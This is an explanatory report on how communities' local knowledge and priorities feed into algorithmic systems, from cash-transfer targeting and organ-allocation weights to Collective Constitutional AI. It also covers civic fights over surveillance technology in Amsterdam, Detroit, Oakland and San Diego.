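Community selection is not always more acceptable than a formula, particularly to people who lose from it. In *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2021) randomly assigned villages in a national cash programme in Niger to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula for finding families short of food. The proxy means test better identified households with low consumption. People who received nothing considered the formulas more legitimate than community selection, which suffered from manipulation and poor information.

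Neighbours may also know less than researchers assume. In *How much do our neighbors really know?*, a study in Central Java, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) found little evidence that neighbours' information captured temporary setbacks. They were testing a common argument for community selection, that neighbours learn of a failed harvest or a lost job before it appears in any official database. According to a seminar notice from FKP (2022), 300 families ranked other households by consumption, neediness and assets and chose who should receive aid. Participants mostly chose households they thought were less wealthy overall.

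This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weight villagers gave to illness in the larger Indonesian programmes. Neighbours can often see that someone is ill but may not notice that a family has cut back on meals.

### Community selection against machine learning

The most direct comparison with machine learning comes from southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to find the poorest 21% of households, measured by consumption per person: a survey formula, community meetings and a model trained on mobile-phone records. The model used 1,578 statistics about each phone, such as how often its owner added credit and how many people they called.

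| Method | Share of the poorest 21% it found | Correlation with consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey formula | 52% | 0.65 |
| Phone-data model | 32% | 0.23 |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 31% | 0.32 |
| Community meeting | 26% | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 21% | 0.00 |

By this measure, the meetings were only slightly better than a lottery. The comparison gives the formula and the phone model an advantage, because the researchers trained both to predict consumption but asked people at the meetings to find households with the lowest "socio-economic status". The meetings again favoured widows and widowers.

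But a different idea of poverty explains less here than it did in Indonesia, because the formula matched people's ratings of their own wealth better than the meetings did, the reverse of the Indonesian result. Neighbours' private ratings were also more accurate than the public meetings, so some knowledge may have been lost in the discussion. Neighbourhood size could matter too. The neighbourhoods averaged roughly 120 households, compared with 54 in the Indonesian experiment, and people may not know that many families well.

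Aiken and colleagues also added the community rankings to the data behind the formula, but this generally did not make the formula more accurate. Adding local knowledge to the data may not be enough to bring it into decisions. A model trained to predict consumption uses the villagers' ranking only as far as it helps to predict consumption. If villagers rank a widow as poor because they think she deserves help, training treats that judgement as noise. To act on it, the operator would have to change what the model predicts or add a rule.

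Measures chosen by experts can also disagree with one another. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested models that predict an index of household assets from phone and satellite data. The models found most of the areas that the index classed as poor. But the index identified only 17 of the 25 areas that a measure of consumption poverty selected. An agency using such a model could report that it is accurate and still miss many of the places the agency meant to help.

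### Child-welfare workers who disagree with the score

People who work with an AI system every day may also notice what it misses. In Allegheny County, the family-screening tool gives staff a risk score, but staff decide whether to investigate. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers. Staff reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation to 9 percentage points, from the 20 that would have resulted from following the scores alone.

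The workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. They could act on that knowledge because they were allowed to disagree with the score. But the 20-point gap comes from a simulation, because the county never let the tool decide every case by itself. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that staff investigated the right families, and the study's findings on accuracy were more mixed.

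The workers use the tool but are not among the families it affects. They can hear a caller hesitate, but they may not know that a child missed school because the bus stopped running. They also work for the agency that investigates families, so they have their own reasons to be cautious. The study is good evidence for giving staff discretion, but it doesn't show that staff can speak for the families, who are largely missing from the county's record of its consultations.

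### Does turning knowledge into data strip its meaning?

In *The Politics of TEK* (1999), the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy objects to the usual way of combining Indigenous people's traditional ecological knowledge (TEK) with science. Nadasdy, who worked with the Kluane First Nation in Canada's Yukon, argues that wildlife managers can use only the parts of TEK that fit their existing methods, such as animal numbers and lines on a map. They discard the stories, relationships and obligations that give those facts their meaning. Managers then use what is left in decisions they still control, so "integrating" the knowledge can increase their power instead of the community's.

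One of his examples concerns wild sheep. Kluane people held that older rams teach younger ones how to behave, so killing an old ram does more harm than the loss of one animal. A simple count of sheep does not reflect this. A modeller could give older rams extra weight, but the model would still leave out the idea that people owe animals respect.

Local knowledge is useful to fisheries researchers because, where surveys are missing, fishers may be the only people who know what has changed. About 80% of the world's fish stocks lack enough data for a formal assessment, according to *New directions for Indigenous and local knowledge research and application* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2024).

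For *Applying Fishers' Ecological Knowledge to Construct Past and Future Lobster Stocks*, Eddy, Gardner and Pérez-Matus (2010) talked to elders on Chile's Juan Fernández islands who had fished for as long as 40 years. From the elders' accounts, they classed past lobster numbers, catches and fishing effort as "high", "moderate" or "low". The fishers said that the grounds nearest the port had been depleted first, a pattern missing from the government records. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a simulation by including the cost of travelling to each ground.

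The researchers then used the simulation to compare ways of rebuilding the fish stock. The best option closed 30% of the area and had fishers cut back after poor seasons. The elders' memories made the simulation possible but aren't an independent test of it, because the researchers chose the prices and travel costs that made its results match the fishers' accounts.

Nadasdy could reply that decades of experience had become three labels in someone else's model. The review by Jones and colleagues partly supports him. Of the 397 studies it examined, 20% were still exploring techniques or checking local knowledge against scientific data. The review concludes that managers still sideline such knowledge when it doesn't fit their usual questions and methods. It also finds that even the newer quantitative studies don't treat local knowledge as a valid way of knowing in its own right.

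His claim about power is less general than his claim about meaning. The arapaima fishers of the Amazon also reduce what they know to a number, but they do the counting and help set the quota. A crude number can serve a community that has a say in how it is used. But even a board with formal authority may have to argue in the managers' terms, because officials can discount other forms of evidence, as they did with Inuit knowledge in the polar bear dispute.

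### When local people are wrong

Local knowledge can be incomplete even when people report it honestly. Fishers who started work after a stock had collapsed may think a poor catch is normal, a problem researchers call *shifting baselines*. Eddy and colleagues therefore used historical accounts as well as the elders' memories, which went back only to about 1967. In the flooded city, long-standing residents may know which streets used to flood but not how a new embankment has changed the river.

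People can also be prejudiced about their neighbours. The Indonesian and Bangladeshi studies found no sign that villagers passed over ethnic minorities. In the original Indonesian experiment, villagers ranked minority households as slightly poorer than otherwise similar ones, which made the minority households more likely to be paid. These findings may not apply where groups are in open conflict, or where the people being judged are unpopular for other reasons. Some callers to Allegheny County's hotline know that a child is in danger, but others may report parents only because they dislike them.

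An override should therefore be open to challenge, just like a score. If the residents' council moves a home up the repair list because "everyone knows" that the family is struggling, any household moved down as a result should be able to ask for the evidence.

### Feature, constraint or override?

Some local knowledge can become a *feature*, a recorded fact that the system uses to calculate a score. This works best when the fact is reasonably stable, can be collected for every household, and helps to predict the target. The drain that backs up is a good candidate, because once residents have pointed it out, inspectors can check every street for the same problem.

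Other local knowledge works better as a constraint that applies regardless of a home's score. Residents may know that a neighbour who depends on an electric breathing machine cannot wait for wiring repairs. The city could put every such home in the first group without deciding how many points the machine is worth. A constraint needs a clear definition, and it works only if the budget can cover every home that qualifies.

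Someone must be able to override the system when nobody could have foreseen that a fact would matter, as with the sheep and the straw. The same is true when a fact is too rare to appear in past cases, depends heavily on context, or is something people would not want in a government database. For example, a woman who has fled a violent husband may tell a trusted council member why she can't stay with relatives while she waits for repairs, but a standard question about this on the application form could put her in danger.

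The order of decisions also matters. In the Indonesian hybrid, villagers ranked households first, and the formula then determined the final selection. This method was no more accurate than community ranking and much less popular, and Alatas and colleagues concluded there was no case for it. They suggested trying the reverse, using the formula first and then letting villagers add very poor households it missed.

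The later experiment with larger payments came close to this. Officials showed villagers a formula-generated list that filled about three-quarters of the places, and villagers could add and remove names. Sumarto and colleagues found higher satisfaction in these villages than in those that used the formula alone. Nobody has compared the two orders at the same stakes, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

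The flooded city could copy that design. The software would fill most of the places on the repair list, and the residents' council would fill the rest and could question the software's choices. The council would need time to visit homes, since villagers ranked less accurately when they were tired, and it should record its reasons where it can do so safely. If it keeps adding homes from the same few streets, analysts can find out what the inspection form is missing there.

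## How is a community's judgement turned into an objective a machine can follow?

If the residents' council fills some places on the repair list, the software still fills the others. To change how it does that, residents have to turn their views about who should come first into a target, weights and limits. This takes six steps:

1. Choose the target and the facts about a home that matter to it.
2. Ask people about their priorities.
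3. Combine their answers, which will conflict.
4. Encode the result as weights, constraints or thresholds.
5. Show people which homes would move up or down.
6. Revise the objective when people dislike what they see or circumstances change.

The public herring workshops in New England ran out of time at the third step, and officials finished the work. Combining answers can determine who gets the money, even though it looks like simple arithmetic.

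### The same answers can produce two winners

Suppose the city and the council agree to score each damaged home from 0 to 1 on three factors: how much the city would save later by repairing it now, the household's hardship, and how long the household has waited. Home A scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), home B (0.4, 0.9, 0.5) and home C (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The city cares mostly about savings. All residents care less about savings than the city does, but 40% put hardship first and 60% put waiting first.

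| Whose weights | Savings, hardship, waiting | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.54 | A, C, B |
| 40% of residents | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.54 | B, C, A |
| 60% of residents | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C, B, A |
| Average of all residents | 0.2, 0.46, 0.34 | 0.386 | 0.664 | 0.636 | B, C, A |

Every resident puts A last, so A, the city's first choice, loses under either method of combining their views. C wins by 60% to 40% if residents vote, but B wins if the council averages their weights.

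The average favours B because it reflects both the size of each group's preference and the number of people who hold it. The minority scores B 0.22 higher than C, and 40% of 0.22 is 0.088. The majority scores C only 0.10 higher than B, and 60% of 0.10 is 0.06.

The gaps depend partly on how analysts convert facts into scores, so the minority's stronger preference may not make this result fair. If analysts had scored B's waiting time as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the average would have put C first, by 0.636 to 0.630, without any resident changing their mind.

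Neither method is a mistake. The council should choose one before anyone knows which homes each would favour, because afterwards people will probably defend whichever method helps them.

### What weights cannot guarantee

Residents might also agree that no home without heat should wait more than 30 days. The council could add heat as a fourth factor, scored 1 for homes without heat and 0 for all others. But a home with heat could still come first by scoring higher on the other three factors. Heat would need more than half of the total weight to put a home without heat first even when it scores 0 on those factors and the other home scores 1 on all of them. Homes without heat would then go ahead of every home with heat from the day they applied, although residents agreed only to a 30-day limit.

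Even a very large weight affects only the order of repairs, so it can't guarantee that a repair is done by a given date. If 50 homes lose heat on the same day and crews can repair 20 a month, some families will wait more than 30 days whatever the weights are.

Under a constraint, the software rejects every schedule that breaks the 30-day limit and chooses the best one left. If no schedule meets the limit, the software can report this, and someone has to hire more crews, lend out heaters or decide who waits. The council should choose that fallback when it adopts the constraint.

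### Working out weights from people's choices

Few residents could say offhand that hardship deserves a weight of 0.46. It's easier to say which of two homes should come first, and analysts can work backwards from many such choices to the weights that best explain them. One common model assumes that a person scores each option with fixed weights but with some random variation. The probability that person *i* chooses option *x* over option *y* is then

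$$P_i(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - y)\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the person's list of weights, and $x$ and $y$ are the two options' lists of scores. The function $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% for a tie and close to 100% when one option is far ahead.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used this model with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its employees chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors, and worked with them over a year:

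1. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and recent donations. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices.
2. Participants who wanted more control wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor.
3. Participants compared their two models on new choices and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 who got this far picked the model fitted to their choices.
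4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the *Borda rule* combined the rankings.

The Borda rule gives a voter's first choice among *m* options *m* − 1 points, the second *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. The option with the most points wins. Eight participants dropped out, but the final system used the models from their first session.

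All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged their suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Share per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

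Participants gave staff the most weight because staff knew the whole operation. As a result, one employee's model had about five times the influence of one recipient organisation's.

WeBuildAI shared control of the objective widely, but not with the affected non-users who ate the food, and none of them had a model of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the service worked and that 412 Food Rescue didn't have their contact details, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

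### Did the voting models make better decisions?

The researchers ran the system on 1,760 past donations and found that it spread them more evenly than the employees had. On a scale from 0 (every organisation receives the same number) to 100 (one receives everything), inequality fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

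Spreading donations evenly is not hard, since random choice scored 32 on the same scale. It is more impressive that the system reached poorer areas with shorter trips. But the researchers did not test a formula written by staff alone, so participation may not explain the improvement. Almost any formula based on distance and need might do better than a busy employee who calls the first organisation that comes to mind. The simulation also accounted for opening hours and food types, but a real organisation can still turn food down.

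Participants learned about one another's priorities through the process. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access.

The Borda rule has a weakness when the set of applicants changes, because a new applicant with no chance of coming first can change who does. With the three flooded homes and 100 residents, C beats B by 160 points to 140. Now suppose home D applies, with scores of (0.4, 0.8, 0.3). It is no better than B on any factor, so nobody ranks it above B. But the minority ranks D above C, while the majority ranks it below both B and C. B now beats C by 240 points to 220, even though most residents still prefer C to B.

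*Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, by Food Rescue Hero, describes a simpler tool that 412 Food Rescue later adopted, called Suggested Nonprofits. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks those that are nearby or haven't received food recently higher. The description mentions research with the lead author of WeBuildAI, but it doesn't mention individual models or votes.

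In the WeBuildAI study, staff put the most weight on travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups also gave roughly equal weight to factors such as poverty and income. The later tool ranks by the two factors staff preferred. Food Rescue Hero says it left out food insecurity data because they are not available everywhere it operates. That is reasonable, but it means the organisation chose its measure of fairness based on the available data rather than a vote.

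*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar kind of voting for AI systems made of models that different people contribute, but says that its own systems were run centrally and did not practise collective governance. It also notes that a system could weight votes by contribution. For a repair list, this would probably favour organisations with data and engineers over the flooded households.

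### Asking patients to weigh priorities for transplants

The most consequential attempt to set weights by asking people involves organ transplants in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for who receives the next organ, uses a points system for lungs and has been developing one for kidneys. The method resembles the repair score. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Request for Feedback* (2022) explains that analysts convert each fact about a patient, such as waiting time, to a rating between 0 and 1. Weights then determine how much each rating counts.

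In early 2022 the network invited anyone to help set priorities for allocating kidneys. Participants compared two kinds of patient at a time, such as one who urgently needs a kidney because dialysis is no longer possible and one who has waited 10 to 15 years. They rated how much more important one was on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely important). This method, the *analytic hierarchy process*, turns comparisons into weights. If a resident said that hardship matters three times as much as waiting, and waiting twice as much as savings, then hardship should matter six times as much as savings. The weights would be 6/9 for hardship, 2/9 for waiting and 1/9 for savings. If the resident instead said that hardship matters only twice as much as savings, the answers would conflict, and the method would compute compromise weights.

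*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports an exercise in which 431 people took part. Staff of transplant hospitals made up 65% of them, patients 10%, and the general public and others 1%, or about four people. Larkin reported the results with everyone counted equally, which let the hospital staff dominate, and with six groups counted equally, which gave those four or so people as much influence as about 280 hospital staff. Neither version is a good measure of what patients want, and Larkin warned the network's kidney committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion survey.

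On average, the groups ranked medical urgency first and living near the donor hospital last. The committee used the results "to help inform their discussions", so this was consultation in Arnstein's terms.

The committee could at least see what different weights would do. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time to simulate a year of transplants from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 kidney policies and built a website where committee members could explore the results.

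The kidney policy has probably stalled. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found problems with organs going to patients out of the official order. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency told the network to pause related work on points systems until it had corrected these problems. HRSA does not say which organs the pause covers, but the points system for kidneys was still in development.

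### Who changed the lung weights?

The lung score took effect in 2023. Its designers had also asked the transplant community to rank priorities, according to *Case Study UNOS* by Decision Lens, the company that supplied the software. The plan gave 25% of the points to a patient's expected survival on the waiting list and 25% to expected survival after a transplant (Organ Donation Alliance, *Changes in Lung Allocation*, 2021).

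Early evidence suggests the score improved access for women, short patients and some patients who are hard to match (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*). But lungs also travelled further, and more of them were allocated out of order.

In November 2025 the network moved to give more weight to short distances, although its lung committee unanimously opposed the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups protested that nobody had consulted patients. They said modelling showed that taking points from factors such as blood type and short stature would increase deaths on the waiting list.

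The board used an emergency procedure that allows public comment after a decision. According to HRSA (2026), the new weights were in use by May 2026, while comments remained open until July 3. Patients could still object, but the rule already affected who received lungs.

The board may have had good reasons. Long flights complicate transplants, and the kidney exercise, which ranked distance last, is weak evidence about lungs. But the original process did not clearly establish who could change the weights later. The American Society of Transplantation had warned that the procedure for changing them was unclear (AST, 2021). A residents' council that helps choose the first weights for a repair list should also ask for a role in any revision, including an emergency one.

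### Writing rules for a chatbot

A community can also express its priorities in words. In 2023 Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

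Polis sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then favoured the remaining ones that had support in both groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. For example, a statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, while one with 60% support in both scores 0.36. The second statement ranks higher even if the first group is so much larger that more people overall support the first statement.

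The researchers rewrote the selected statements as principles and used them to train a model, which learned partly by judging answers against those principles. Compared with a model trained on principles Anthropic had written, this model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Public input can therefore change a model without making it less capable, at least in the versions they tested.

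The method is less helpful when groups want opposite things. In the flooded city, it would probably find that both groups want savings to count for less. It would discard "hardship should come first" and "waiting should come first", so someone would still have to choose between homes B and C.

The participants were also a sample chosen to resemble American adults, rather than people whom a particular system had scored or denied a benefit. The experiment tested a way of collecting and combining views, but it did not give affected non-users control, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

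According to its documentation for the Claude 3 models (2024), Anthropic added a principle on disability rights that came from the experiment. But Anthropic's staff wrote the longer constitution it published in January 2026, with feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, does not describe a public vote.

### Who writes the menu?

Somebody chooses the options before participants answer any question. In the food-rescue project, the researchers selected factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and that could be measured with reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation to avoid prejudiced answers. They also chose the Borda rule for combining rankings. Participants seemed happy with it, but one said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be".

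In the kidney exercise, the committee chose the factors before the comparisons began. A few days in, the organisers reworded one option to ask people to imagine choosing between a nearby patient and one who could be reached only by a very long flight. The new wording may have been clearer, but a different distance could have produced a different weight.

Some participants rejected the questions. Several suggested a separate exception process for patients who cannot have dialysis, which would be an override instead of a weight. Another participant wanted the network to fix its transport problems so that distance would matter less. Larkin printed these comments beside the ratings, but the calculation could not include them.

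Even a project with extensive community involvement has to narrow the range of concepts it uses. In a Montréal project described in *The urban right to AI*, 30 community organisations helped define what makes a public space inclusive. They produced 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between images, which the researchers used to adjust an image generator. These comparisons could not recover any concept lost when the project reduced the list to six criteria.

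The flooded city could reduce this problem by publishing every factor residents propose, with a reason for each one it rejects. It should also let residents answer that two homes deserve equal priority, or that the question leaves out something important.

### What if people don't have settled priorities?

People's priorities can also change when they are asked to state them. In the food-rescue project, one employee favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a general rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared individual recipients, because the choices reminded her of daily work. She eventually kept the model based on her comparisons. A volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter.

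Some of this inconsistency shows up in the models' predictions. One volunteer's fitted model correctly predicted only 56% of 50 new choices, little better than chance, while the volunteer's own written rule predicted 80%. Another participant's fitted model predicted 94%. A system that gives both fitted models a vote weights them equally, even though the first is a much poorer guess at its participant's views.

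People may also have no preference. Residents in Montréal later compared images from the adjusted and original generators. They preferred the adjusted version in 700 judgements and the original in 300, but were neutral in the other 1,100. Reporting only that 70% of the clear preferences favoured the adjusted one would leave out the neutral judgements, which were more than half of the total.

The council could ask residents for both general rules and individual choices, then show them where their answers conflict. If small changes in the answers would reverse the order of two homes, as with B and C, the council could treat them as tied and draw lots. This would be more honest than choosing which family gets a roof based on a difference in the third decimal place.

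### Can people gain by giving false answers?

Residents may also exaggerate their priorities. Under averaging, the 60% who favour C lose to the 40% who favour B. But if those in the majority move just 0.1 of their weight from hardship to waiting, reporting (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), C wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The minority could respond by claiming to care only about hardship, which would put B back in front by 0.696 to 0.644. The averages would then reflect who exaggerated most effectively rather than what residents want.

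Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely in their system, because each person's model helps decide many unpredictable donations, which makes it hard for a participant to tell which false answer would bring more food next month. They add that researchers still need to test this in practice.

The argument is weaker for home repairs. A family knows roughly how long it has waited and how much hardship it faces, and it needs to win only once. It can favour whichever factor helps its own home without understanding the software.

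A majority vote between two homes gives nobody a reason to lie. But Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that with three or more possible winners, no voting rule can always prevent strategic answers unless it lets one person decide or leaves the result partly to chance. The council could instead set each weight to the median, the middle answer when all answers are in order. Exaggerating an answer that is already above the median does not move it. But in this example the medians are the majority's weights, so the 40% who put hardship first would have no influence on the result.

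## What happened when communities tried to change or stop AI systems that govern them?

Even if a residents' council agreed on a fair set of weights, the city could refuse to use them, and several communities have been in roughly that position with real systems. The five cases below start with a county that gave affected families no formal role and end with a city that switched off a surveillance network after years of local opposition. In these cases, systems were stopped or restricted more often than anyone changed what they look for.

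### Allegheny County: no role for the families

Allegheny County put its family-screening tool through an outside ethical review and two evaluations, and called the process a model of responsible practice. According to Pandey and Saxena, the county's published FAQ lists six meetings about the project. Three were early sessions for "key external stakeholders", meaning agencies, advocates and other professionals. At community meetings, participants discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had.

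Researchers who worked with affected families separately recorded a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection, even to reject it. The ethical review found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument available. Accuracy matters because mistakes harm both the families wrongly investigated and the children whom staff overlook, but a more accurate score doesn't answer an objection to what the score measures.

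The families had no legal power over the tool's design, and nothing in the documents suggests that they changed the tool. Staff could disagree with a score, and they narrowed a racial gap by doing so.

### Amsterdam: an objection and a failed pilot

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could object formally through the city's Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates. Officials asked the council about Smart Check, a model that would score new welfare applications and pick out those to investigate for possible fraud or error. Guo, Geiger and Braun report in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, that the council opposed the model. Its advice did not bind the city, which went ahead with a pilot.

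The city had tried hard to make the model fair. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out nationality and gender. An early version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In 2023 the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications over three months. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did not bring the improvement over caseworkers that the city wanted. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

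The Participation Council got the result it wanted, but probably not because of its influence. The model failed tests that the city had chosen. If the model had passed, the city could still have gone ahead, even though the recipients' objection would have been just as strong.

### Detroit: outvoted, then given a law with an exception

In 2017 Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software and began using it with Project Green Light, a network of cameras around the city. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police did so without public input or approval from the city council. A coalition of civil rights groups then spent years asking the council to end the contract. Its members could lobby and speak at hearings, but only the council could vote on the contract.

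The contract came up for extension in September 2020. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. The council extended the contract.

Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a claim about racial injustice into one preference among others, which those others could then outweigh. They may be right, but Tate's point also deserves an answer. Crime victims are also affected by the system without using it, and nobody at the hearing could show how many victims agreed with either side.

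In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. Police can continue or expand their use of such technology without that approval in "exigent circumstances", or emergencies, and the ordinance lets them define what counts as one. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope" and said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena regard such exhaustion as a harm in itself, caused by officials who repeatedly ask for testimony and don't respond to it. One organiser's account isn't enough to establish how common such exhaustion is, though volunteers in Oakland described something similar.

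Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search, later won a more specific limit through a lawsuit. Under a settlement that the American Civil Liberties Union announced in June 2024, officers may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone. The software still searches for faces in the same way.

### Oakland: a commission that must be heard

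By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed a version of a law called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. These laws generally require elected officials to vote in public before police acquire surveillance technology. Oakland's version also requires advice from its Privacy Advisory Commission.

The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) traces the commission to a 2013 plan for a citywide surveillance centre, which would have combined more than 700 cameras with plate readers and facial recognition. After protests, the council limited the centre to the port and airport. It created the nine-member commission in 2016 and passed the surveillance ordinance in 2018.

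The commission had some early successes. It drafted a policy, which the council adopted, requiring police to get a warrant before using devices that imitate phone towers to locate people. In 2019 the city banned facial recognition software. The commission had much more trouble with automated licence plate readers. These cameras use software to read the plates of passing cars, check them against lists of wanted vehicles and store the time and place of each sighting.

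Most of the dispute is about constraints on how long police keep plate records, who may search them and for what purpose. Few people would object to software reading a plate correctly, but mistakes matter too. In 2019 sheriff's deputies from a neighbouring county drew their guns on Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, and his brother after a reader wrongly identified their rental car as stolen.

### The lawsuit over Oakland's records

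Oakland police policy limited storage of the records to six months and promised audits. In 2021 the police admitted that they had been keeping records for two years and had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. They had also given the FBI more access than the policy allowed. The police had therefore changed the constraints without asking the commission or the council.

In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the missing documents. When the police produced only some of them, Hofer sued the city in September under a clause in the ordinance that lets anyone sue.

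The *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021), filed by Hofer and Secure Justice, the non-profit he directs, gives an example of why the documents mattered. Police had said that 147 emails showed the value of searching old records, but refused to show them to the commission. The commission could not check this claim until police released some of the emails after threats of legal action. According to the petition, most of the searches in those emails began within 48 hours of an incident, which would not justify keeping records for two years, and only one email showed that the readers had helped to investigate a crime. This is one side's account, based on an incomplete set of emails.

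The petitioners also question how police used the ordinance's exception for emergencies. The ordinance defines an emergency narrowly, as a danger of death or serious injury, or an imminent threat to evidence of a death or serious injury. In January 2020, police flew a drone during a planned search for which they already had a warrant.

The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, told The Oaklandside that there had been misunderstandings about what needed to go to the commission, not deliberate obstruction by the police. The commission's members were volunteers with no lawyer or investigator of their own. Two of them privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest.

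The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission has since received some of the reports the ordinance requires. In 2025 it received the police's annual report on a database search system (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). In April 2026 an officer answered questions about a tool that tracks whom a phone contacts, and the police agreed to state whether they had found any violations (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). In June the commission accepted a report on footage from cameras that watch for illegal dumping (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). These records show that the police now report to the commission, but not whether the reports are complete. In November 2025 Hofer's group sued again, asking a court to stop the city from using license plate readers and to enforce public records law (Davis Vanguard, *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate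 Readers*, 2025).

### Oakland's council overrules the commission

That same autumn, Oakland considered a new contract with Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers to police. The commission voted 4–2 against it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In November, more than 100 people signed up to speak to a council committee, most of them opposed, and the committee then split 2–2. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reported that the tie kept the contract from reaching the full council.

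Four weeks later the full council approved it anyway, voting 7–1 for a two-year, $2 million contract, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025).

The opponents may still have won concessions. *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, an automated summary from Particle News, lists amendments that ban sharing data with immigration authorities, require two approvals for any new data sharing, and require quarterly independent audits. If the summary is right, the council rejected the commission's advice but tightened the constraints that people had complained about.

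### San Diego: three rounds of advice

San Diego has fought over two camera networks. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group that took part, recounts the history. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, mainly to study traffic and parking. Police later realised that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the cameras to investigate crimes. Privacy and civil rights groups formed a coalition, and by late summer 2020 the network was off.

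The city then passed the TRUST Ordinance, which took effect in 2022 and works much like Oakland's law. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board reviews surveillance technology and advises the city council, which makes the final decision. The police soon proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock license plate readers.

| Period | Board's advice | Council's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June to August 2023 | Reject both the cameras and the plate readers | Approved the cameras 7–2 and the readers 6–3 |
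| November to December 2025 | Stop using the readers until police make listed changes | Kept the cameras 6–2 and the readers 5–3 |
| April to November 2026 | Reject the readers until police fully address its recommendations | Ended use of the readers 7–0 and of the cameras 5–2 |

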